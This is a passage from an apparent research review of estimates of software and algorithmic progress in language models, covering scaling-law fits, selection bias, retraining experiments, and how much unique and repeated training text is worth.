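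They also estimated the Transformer's contribution by letting the formula give Transformers a lower loss than other architectures. The estimated compute-equivalent gain was 7.2×, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 46×. A gain of 7.2× equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

Extended over 2014–2023, the estimated rate gives a total gain of about 22,000×. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so compute contributed more. A Shapley calculation likewise attributed 60–95% of the improvement in predictions to compute and data scaling, and the rest to software. Ho and colleagues warn against taking the 22,000× literally. Nothing in their data shows a gain even half that large, and some recent methods might be of little use in a small model.

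The stated uncertainty has grown since the first version. The preprint by Ho and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8× to 6.3× a year. The version presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, kept the central estimate at about eight months but gave a wider interval of 2 to 22 months, even though the confidence level was only 90%. In February 2026, Epoch AI listed the estimate as 3× a year with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. Converting 22 months and 2 months to annual rates gives the same limits, so this appears to be the NeurIPS interval labelled as 95% instead of 90%. Anson Ho, the first author, says the interval is wider than the preprint's because it uses updated data. He adds that Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, found a bug in the code, but that it made little difference to the results.

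The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study for a rate of 2–6× a year, which is close to the preprint's narrower interval and leaves out most of the later uncertainty.

### Estimates from newer models

Perplexity on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to whether a model can write software, and the 2024 data end before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Analysts who want a more useful measure can turn to benchmarks, but few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. Older models score near zero on a test that is hard enough to separate this year's models, and within a year or two the best models get nearly everything right.

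MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, avoids this by using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI for models from 2023 to 2025 and drew a line for each level of the index, at five-point intervals. The 60× figure is an average of the slopes that gives more weight to levels with more models on the line. His lower figure, 16× a year, is the median slope.

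Because each line runs through the lowest compute figures, a model whose compute is badly underestimated can set the trend, while an overestimated one usually drops out. An early version of the analysis gave 200× a year until Scher corrected a couple of mistaken entries. He then removed the record-setting models one at a time and redrew the lines, and most of them stayed steep. He also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to about 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so the extra compute it uses when answering makes up for some of the reduction in training compute.

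Scher's overall forecast for catch-up progress was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. A critic who considered the method unreliable still expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year. However, the critic thought such falls overstate real progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with short-lived benchmarks by joining them into one scale. They assumed that

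score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests. Fitting the curve to 1,324 scores gave capabilities for 179 models and difficulties for 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same approach, with different units, for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI reported OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as leading in September 2026 with 166 points.

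A second formula, C = k × ln F + b, relates capability to software progress. C is capability, F is training compute, k is the capability gained for each unit increase in ln F, and b reflects the quality of the software. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute and little else. The estimate used three such families, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. Among leading models that did not learn from a stronger one, b rose by 0.297 a year. With unchanged software, a developer would have needed to raise ln F by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 to get the same improvement, which means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6. Software progress was therefore about 6× a year.

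That result depends heavily on twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. The Llama 3.1 figure is higher because extra compute seems to have helped those models less, so more of the general improvement is attributed to software. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure closer to practical work. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the horizon depends only on effective compute, then

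growth of horizon = ε × (growth of compute + growth of software)

with all growth rates in logarithms. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute rises by 1%. Rearranging gives

growth of software = (growth of horizon / ε) − growth of compute

Doubling every seven months is a continuous growth rate of about 1.19 a year. Given their estimate of 0.454 for ε, effective compute must have grown at about 1.19 / 0.454 = 2.62, or roughly 14-fold a year. They put software growth at 1.265, or about 3.5-fold a year, which implies that compute grew at about 1.35, or 3.9-fold a year.

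This estimate has the advantage of including improvements from post-training. Its weakness is again the slope, ε, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated from only two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Small changes in ε change the result a lot. With the same growth rates, an ε of 0.40 would give about 5× a year and an ε of 0.50 would give 2.8×.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a larger dataset of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The paper fits a formula in which the log-odds of a correct answer depend on compute, release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.789 to the log-odds, and moving from the first release period to the last added 0.692. Software progress shared by all developers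 therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5×. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly 3.5× a year.

This result also depends on which models are included. Applying the same conversion to their figures for the 122 models from major developers gives a total gain of 2.2×, which is not statistically significant. For the half of those models with the most compute, the gain is about 51×. In the full sample, all the shared progress came before mid-2024.

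| Estimate | Data | Method | Software progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a time trend | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3× in the preprint (95%), 1.5×–64× at NeurIPS (90%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Models from 2023–2025, average of ten benchmarks | Lines on a graph | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted) | 2×–200× (80%, around his forecast of 20×) |
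| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 179 models on 38 benchmarks, slope from 12 Llama models | Capability as a function of compute and software quality | 6× | 1×–50× across the Llama families |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | METR time horizons, slope from two model families | Growth of horizon minus growth of compute | 3.5× | 1.9×–37× (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | 809 models, 2022–2025 | Regression on compute, period and developer | About 3.5× | 1.6×–11× across the samples above |

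### Selection bias

In the 2024 paper's formula, software quality depends only on the date, so a university group and a leading company would have equally good methods in the same month. But Mertens and colleagues found that small developers would have needed about 60 times as much compute to match Nvidia and Microsoft, the two most efficient developers in their sample, and only 2.3 times as much to match DeepSeek. Even within one developer, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

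Such differences would only add noise if they had nothing to do with how much compute and data developers use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that they are probably connected, because a developer can test its methods in small experiments before deciding how much to scale up. To keep the algebra short, he considers only the data term of the scaling law:

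ln L = constant − β ln D − β g Y − β q

Here g is the true rate of software progress and q is a developer's advantage over the average for its date. The analyst can see L, D and Y but not q. If developers with a high q also tend to use more data, the estimated effect of data includes some of the effect of their better software.

Two more quantities are enough to show the size of the error. Let s be the annual growth of ln D. Let r be the amount by which q tends to rise when ln D is one unit above its trend. Whitfill's result then reduces to

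estimated β = β × (1 + r)

estimated g = (g − r s) / (1 + r)

If better developers use more data, r is positive and the estimated rate of progress is too low; if they use less, the estimate is too high. Whitfill finds both plausible, because a company with a strong data operation probably also has good methods, but a company whose methods already put it ahead has less need for a huge dataset.

He tested the effect with simulated data, keeping the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and setting true progress at 45% a year. The standard method gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between software quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed developers differ, so they are only illustrative.

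The fitted value of β gives a clue to the real size of the bias. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave 0.04. They calculate the rate of progress by dividing by β, so if only β is wrong, their logarithmic growth rate is about nine times too high. Correcting it would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and reduce progress from 2.7× a year to 1.1×.

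Selection bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In Whitfill's formula, a fall in β from 0.37 to 0.04 requires r to be about −0.89. Putting that value and the 2024 estimate of 0.90 for data efficiency into the second equation gives a true rate g of 0.10 − 0.89s. This is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts their average growth at 2.5-fold a year, so software would have had to get worse every year. Ho and colleagues offer another explanation for their low β, which is that about 80% of their models with known compute fall in a range where steep and shallow scaling laws have similar slopes. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass figure and accepts that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

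The later estimates avoid some of this problem. Mertens and colleagues allow for a lasting advantage for each developer, though they have too few models to let it change over time. The two estimates with slopes from single model families compare models with nearly the same software, so differences between developers can't distort the slope. However, both rely on very few models.

### Few models and uncertain compute

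A larger sample of recent frontier models would help, but their developers rarely disclose training compute. Cunningham and colleagues name uncertain compute figures for models since 2024 as the main weakness in the data on algorithmic efficiency. Mertens and colleagues filled gaps with outside estimates, including one of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. When they repeated their analysis without these estimates, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier. Public figures for post-training compute are even scarcer.

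A rate estimated from only two models can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold drop every month compounds to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. When Scher included less certain compute estimates, among them the one for Grok 4, his four highest capability levels all gave rates above 100 million-fold a year. His main results exclude those estimates, but several of the remaining trend lines still have only two points. The gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4 may mean only that xAI used more compute than it needed, and no statistical method can recover a general trend from one such pair.

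Across the pretraining estimates that Epoch AI collected, the error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho accepts most of the criticisms, including Whitfill's criticism of Ho's own paper, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy." He still believes software progress is "several times per year." Estimates from different methods are consistent with rapid progress, and he doubts this is a coincidence. The estimates also fit the results from image recognition and what Amodei has reported from inside Anthropic. Ho adds a simpler, direct comparison between two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Given how scores rose with compute in earlier GPT models, this implies an improvement of 2–5× a year.

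The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates share data. Several of the recent ones use Epoch AI's compute figures, and two take part of their slope from the same Llama 3.1 models. The gpt-oss comparison shares less with the others, but it covers only one pair of models on one test. Ho's best guess of 10× a year is above most of the central estimates because he tries to allow for post-training, and he admits that his guess might change from day to day.

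Researchers still use the older figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) draws on the 2022 and 2024 halving times, and Cunningham and colleagues use 3× and 3.5× a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3× to 60×. Together, the estimates make a rate close to 1× hard to believe, but they do little to distinguish between 3× and 10× a year. Over five years, the lower rate would cut the compute needed for a given capability about 240-fold, and the higher rate would cut it 100,000-fold.

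## Experiments that retrain old and new methods

Researchers can avoid the selection bias in estimates from published models by training the models themselves. They train models with the old and new methods on the same data, using several amounts of compute for each, and compare the losses. They set both the method and the compute, so the runs with more compute can't also have hidden advantages in method. Whitfill recommends experiments for this reason. Researchers can also count the operations in their own training runs instead of guessing the compute.

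Retraining old and new methods is expensive, so researchers use tiny runs. They also have to choose which changes to test, and if they tune an old method badly, it will look worse than it was.

In the most detailed study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012–2023. Its final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip.

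### Reverting one change at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, in which they took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and modern components, replaced one component with an alternative, and retrained the model on C4, a collection of web pages. They compared how much compute each version needed to bring its loss down to 5.3, the lowest level that every version reached. A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, so these models predict text badly.

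| Component | What it does | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Transforms the numbers inside each layer | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding | Tells the network the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Placement of normalization | Keeps the numbers in a stable range | After each layer to before it | 1.87× |
| Type of normalization | Same | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09× |
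| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how the step size changes during training | Among three common schedules | Under 1.05× |
| Optimizer | Turns errors into parameter updates | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |

Analysts usually multiply gains like these, so a 2× gain and a 3× gain make 6×. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by reverting four components at once (activation function, position encoding, normalization and schedule) to make a "Retro" Transformer, close to the 2017 original. The gains found by reverting each component alone multiply to 3.55×, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the Retro one. When they included the step from an LSTM to the Retro Transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the measured overall gain was 7.9×. Nearly all of that gap comes from the same four components. One possible reason is that an old component works worse among new ones than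 in the model it came from, so reverting components one at a time exaggerates each one's gain.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33× figure comes from curves fitted to many training runs. Comparing individual runs instead gives 2.7×, not far below 3.55×. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found hardly any shortfall in a similar experiment. They trained GPT-2-style models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps each variant needed to match the unmodified model.

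| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

In the smaller model, the three separate gains multiply to 3.65×, close to the 3.48× that Sanderson and colleagues measured for the combination. Whether gains multiply may therefore depend on which changes researchers combine.

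Either way, the changes in these experiments account for far less than 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their 7.9× by other studies' estimates for mixture-of-experts models (2×), better datasets (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.6×). This gave about 76×, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from methods that save more compute in larger runs. Sanderson and colleagues had already proposed a division between compute-independent changes, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm in small models. They put layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention in the compute-independent group. They put the Transformer, mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention in the compute-dependent group. (Sparse attention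 compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing part of the comparison.)

Sanderson and colleagues' experiments only weakly support the division between compute-dependent and compute-independent changes. The larger model used little more than twice the compute of the smaller one, yet the supposedly compute-independent changes lost about half their combined benefit at the larger size. The two compute-dependent changes improved with size but never beat the unmodified model. However, both ended with a lower loss than the unmodified 110-million-parameter model, which should make their gains at least 1 under Sanderson and colleagues' definition, so the losses and gains are inconsistent. Their best evidence comes from the literature. In the original Transformer paper's translation tests, the Transformer matched earlier systems with 20 to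 50 times less compute.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the idea over a much wider range. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what it has read, whereas a Transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones. They trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million, tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and fitted a curve to the best results at each amount of compute:

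L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could remove. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute increases.

| Design | α |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

The gap between the designs widens as compute grows because the LSTM's curve is shallower. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. At the compute used for notable models in 2017, the extrapolated gap is about 77×.

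The exponents also determine how fast the gain grows with compute. By the earlier formula, it grows as C^(q/p − 1), where C is now the new method's compute instead of the old one's, p is the LSTM's exponent and q is the Transformer's. For the Retro Transformer, q/p − 1 is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33, so every tenfold increase in its compute roughly doubles the gain.

Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 as negligible and conclude that the changes to the Transformer since 2017 help equally at all scales. That is reasonable within the range of their runs, but the difference matters over a long extrapolation, because the same formula would double the modern Transformer's advantage over the Retro one between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP. Switching from SGD to AdamW also left the exponent nearly unchanged.

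Results from earlier studies differed on whether architecture affects the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol in which Transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs on speech, and studies of other tasks in which the exponent hardly changed between architectures.

### How to split compute between parameters and data

The other scale-dependent change corrected a rule of thumb for dividing compute between parameters and training data. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can increase one only by reducing the other. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into parameters. Under their rule, ten times the compute means 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann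 and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models, a parameter count that left out part of the network, and a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of every training run.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of the error instead of measuring it. They assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct and worked out the loss that a developer following Kaplan's rule would get from a given amount of compute. They then found the smaller amount that reaches the same loss with the right split between model size and training data. The ratio between the two amounts is the gain.

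At the scales Kaplan and colleagues had tested, the two rules nearly agree. The formula gives a gain of about 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 1.8 at 10^21 and 7 at 10^23. A budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP shows why the gain grows. Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla law gives one with about 6 billion parameters trained on 370 billion tokens. The Kaplan model is trained on so little text for its size that nearly all its avoidable loss comes from lack of data, and a properly balanced model could match it with 3.7 times less compute.

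This calculation shows how much a developer who had followed Kaplan's rule exactly would have gained from the correction. For many historical models, nobody knows which rule, if any, the developers followed.

### Reconstructing the historical total

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated each gain to the scale of notable models in 2023 and combined them. They assumed that these models' training compute grew 4.1-fold a year and reached 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers with Kaplan's split gave 352×, correcting the split gave 3.7×, and everything else gave 2.6×, of which mixture-of-experts accounts for 2×. The product is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012.

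Because these factors multiply, the natural way to compare their contributions is by their logarithms. The natural logarithm of the 3,360× total is 8.12. The switch to Transformers contributes 5.86 and the corrected split 1.31, so these two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. Earlier versions of the paper gave different totals, including 6,930× by 2023 in Gundlach and colleagues' conference abstract and 21,400× by 2025 in the version that Forethought used, but the two changes' share stayed close to 90%.

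The 22,000× estimate is still 6.5 times larger than 3,360×. Better data, better tokenizers, many small untested changes or a small error in the exponents could explain the difference. Even closing the gap completely would not prove much, because the 22,000× estimate is very uncertain.

The total is also very sensitive to the scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they held the predicted loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and from 17× to 2.16 million× when they let the whole curve move, although the curves in the second case no longer fit the measured losses. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every case, so the experiments are better evidence of where the gains came from than of how large they were.

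### Measured progress without new inventions

Suppose someone invents the Transformer in 2017, when it is 77 times as efficient as an LSTM, and nobody improves it afterward. Developers only train larger ones, using 4.1 times as much compute each year. The efficiency gain grows with compute (C) as C^0.33, so it rises by a factor of 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6, every year. By 2023 the unchanged Transformer is about 1,200 times as efficient as an LSTM would be at the same level of performance. An analyst who measures progress against the LSTM will report that efficiency improved by roughly 60% a year for six years, even though nobody invented anything after 2017.

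Matching the 2023 model with an LSTM would take 1,200× more compute, but that figure doesn't measure how quickly researchers find better methods. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes concludes that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of this kind. If he is right, the measured rate of progress would have dropped sharply had compute stopped growing. This matters for forecasts of automated AI research and for proposals to limit research.

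As with mixture-of-experts models, the rate of progress depends on the reference method. The 2023 model shows no progress over the 2017 Transformer when both are trained with the same split of compute. The Chinchilla split gains nothing over a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule at around 10^19 FLOP, but past 10^22 FLOP the gain grows about 1.6-fold a year if compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that, in general, fast progress relative to an old method does not guarantee progress relative to current models, even if the fast progress is certain to continue.

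Small developers have gained much less than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that developers training with 10^16 FLOP have seen a total gain of perhaps 20×, less than the 32× expected from Moore's law over a decade. Scale dependence also makes good methods harder to find, since a method that would help enormously in a large run might look useless in a small test.

Forethought used the earlier version of the paper to calculate how fast methods would have improved with compute held constant. The 21,400× gain between 2017 and 2025 means the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7 months. If every run had used 10^18 FLOP, the gain over the same years would have been 155×, or a halving every 13 months. By this estimate, growing compute roughly doubled the apparent speed of progress.

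The 13-month halving time applies only to runs of 10^18 FLOP. The estimated gain at 10^16 FLOP is 20×, which would give a halving time of about 22 months over the same eight years. The halving time also depends on the period chosen. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach spreads the same 155× over 2012–2023 and gets 1.58× a year, a halving every 18 months. Most of the 155× comes from a single change, the switch to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 2.6× to changes they treat as independent of scale. Spread over 2017–2023, that gain would mean a halving about every 52 months.

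### Objections and larger experiments

Cunningham and colleagues treat the scaling experiments as conclusive, but Ho is more cautious in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and under 10^17 for the LSTMs, while Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to as much as 10^23. Ho points out that scale dependence might itself change with scale. The trends could change somewhere in those five orders of magnitude, and the small runs would not show it.

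The LSTM's slope is the weakest part of the extrapolation because researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and hardly anyone has made the same effort for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues did check that one layer beat two at every size they tried and that their Transformer exponent was close to other published values. They acknowledge that a more thorough search for LSTM settings might narrow the gap or change its slope.

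Larger experiments start from Transformers, so they can't test the LSTM comparison. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han retrained published recipes from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with up to 10^19 FLOP. Six years of better methods gave a 3.7× gain, or 1.24× a year, on ten fairly easy benchmarks. That fits the finding that changes since the Transformer have been modest, although Patel and Han warn that some may help only in bigger models. They attribute a considerably larger gain to data.

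The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides another check. Entrants compete to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold improvement, according to METR (2026). The contest began from a GPT-2-style baseline, so Gundlach treats the gain as progress since 2019 and calculates an improvement of 1.61× a year in FLOP. The changes helped larger models about as much as small ones, which supports his view that most changes don't depend on scale.

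At the contest's average rate of improvement, methods would have improved 6.77× between 2019 and 2023, but Gundlach's experiments imply only 2.85×. He thinks some of the difference comes from tricks that suit the contest and won't work in larger models, but that the paper probably also left out some real innovations.

*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on Byrnes's post, makes a similar complaint, that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations when the field has produced more than 40. These include Muon, a newer optimizer that the commenter values at about 2×. One of the paper's authors replied that the paper covers only 2012 to early 2023 and that many of the listed methods came later. This defends the reconstruction, but it also means that the 88% figure can't simply be applied to progress since then.

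Measuring progress by loss raises a different problem. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web pages and scored it on text from the same source. That score would probably miss much of the benefit of a dataset that mainly improves benchmark results. Their estimate of at most 3× for data comes from other studies, and they left it out of the 3,360× figure. Ho adds that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

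The gain from mixture-of-experts was probably larger than the figure used in the reconstruction. Gundlach and colleagues entered it as a constant 2×, a cautious figure from the literature, because such models are hard to train at small scale. Forethought cites two later studies that disagree about the gain over an ordinary Transformer. One estimates 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Replacing the 2× with 7× would raise the reconstructed total to about 11,800× and the scale-dependent share to about 97%.

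## Counting training data

Experiments that hold the data fixed can't show how much of AI's progress came from larger or better datasets. Estimating that share would require measuring data as a separate input. The obvious unit is the token, which works fairly well for a single pass over web text but badly for much of the data developers now pay for.

### What a token count leaves out

Other units are narrower or more misleading. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) uses Epoch AI's figures, which count tokens for language models, pictures for image models and timesteps for game-playing systems, so readers can compare sizes only within one kind of system. Text can also be counted in documents or bytes. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) tests these measures on PDFs from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web that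 supplies much of the text in training datasets. Common Crawl used to cut files off at about one megabyte, which affected only 23% of the documents, but these held 63% of the text. Bytes are also a poor guide for PDFs, because images and fonts take up most of the file.

Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and developers use different ones. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised in 2024), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues give a range of 0.2 to 0.5 tokens per byte. The same terabyte of text can therefore count as anywhere from 200 billion to 500 billion tokens.

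A token count can also mean either the text a developer holds or the text the model processes. If a developer has U unique tokens and trains on them for R passes, or epochs, the model processes D = RU tokens. Few reports separate these as clearly as *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model and lists both "unique tokens" and "training exposure", which includes repeats. Even there, the same passage can appear in several "unique" documents, because the developers removed exact copies of whole documents from all their sources but near-copies only from the Tamil ones.

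Training compute alone doesn't show how many tokens a model was trained on or how many of them were unique. The model in the earlier example has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By C = 6ND, a model with twice the parameters and half the tokens takes the same compute. The 15 trillion tokens could also be one pass over 15 trillion unique tokens or four passes over 3.75 trillion.

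Analysts who estimate data from compute have to assume a ratio of tokens to parameters. Villalobos and colleagues did this for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, whose developers did not report dataset sizes. They took an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for each model and the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, so that

D = √(20C / 6)

which gives about 13 trillion tokens. But developers often train a smaller model on more text than this ratio recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about ten times as many tokens per parameter. At its ratio, the same compute would imply 41 trillion tokens.

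### The value of repeated text

The difference between unique and processed tokens matters because repeated text can be worth less than new text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained models on the same total number of tokens but different amounts of unique text. Models with less unique text always had a higher loss, but the difference was negligible for a few epochs, or passes over the data. This led to the rule of thumb that up to about four epochs are nearly as good as new data. After that, repeated tokens steadily lose value.

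Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value directly. They define it as

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

where U_eq is the number of new tokens that would give the same loss in a single pass. Suppose a developer trains for four epochs on 1 billion unique tokens, and the model does as well as one trained once on 3.1 billion. The 3 billion repeated tokens then did the work of 2.1 billion new ones, so η is 0.7.

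In Chai and Xiong's experiments, each token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of tokens processed per parameter. That is four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. The formula also gives about ten for the model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, but that model is almost 200 times as large as the largest one they used to derive it.

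They also measured how much worse a model does with repeated text than with the same amount of new text. The extra loss, in bits per byte so that the tokenizer doesn't affect it, was

ΔL ≈ 0.02 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) × N / U

The loss added by repetition therefore grows with the number of epochs and shrinks with the amount of unique text per parameter. For four epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, z is about 0.6 and the added loss is about 0.01 bits per byte, which is consistent with the rule of thumb.

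The formula helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate less repetition. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near 4 on web text. The number of new tokens that a repeated dataset is equivalent to therefore depends on the model.

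Two runs with the same model size, unique tokens and epochs can still end with different losses. Repeating each part of a dataset several times in a row, rather than going through the whole dataset several times, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. The type of text also affects the loss. After 16 epochs on code from GitHub, a small model's loss was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the same model trained on books showed no such rise.

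Discounting repeats, as Muennighoff and colleagues did in their scaling law, does not make the token a reliable unit, because some repeats have negative value, which no discount between 0 and 1 can represent. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check did worse than a single pass over the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues had already noted that their law underestimates the loss of runs that go wrong, such as one with 44 epochs.

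Researchers still disagree about how much repeated text is worth. In 2026, Chai and Xiong found that repeated text keeps more of its value as tokens per parameter increase, whereas Qin and colleagues inferred the opposite from a fitted law. Chai and Xiong trust their own result more because they measured the values directly in training runs, and small errors in a fitted curve can greatly change the inferred value of a repeat. But their models had at most 2 billion parameters and were trained without weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameter values small and makes repetition less harmful. Frontier developers may be able to repeat text more often than these experiments suggest.

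### How much public text there is

The best-known estimate of the world's supply of training text grew about 30-fold between 2022 and 2024, although the amount of text hardly changed. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion, and that developers would probably use it up before 2026. In 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues revised the estimate to about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

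Most of the increase came from two findings about training. The 2022 estimate assumed that about half of a good dataset had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better, which raised the estimate fivefold because web pages are far more plentiful. The finding that models can train on the same text for several epochs raised it by another factor of two to five, for a combined increase of 10- to 25-fold. The supply of data therefore depends partly on methods, and a technique that made a tenth epoch useful would increase it even if nobody wrote anything new.

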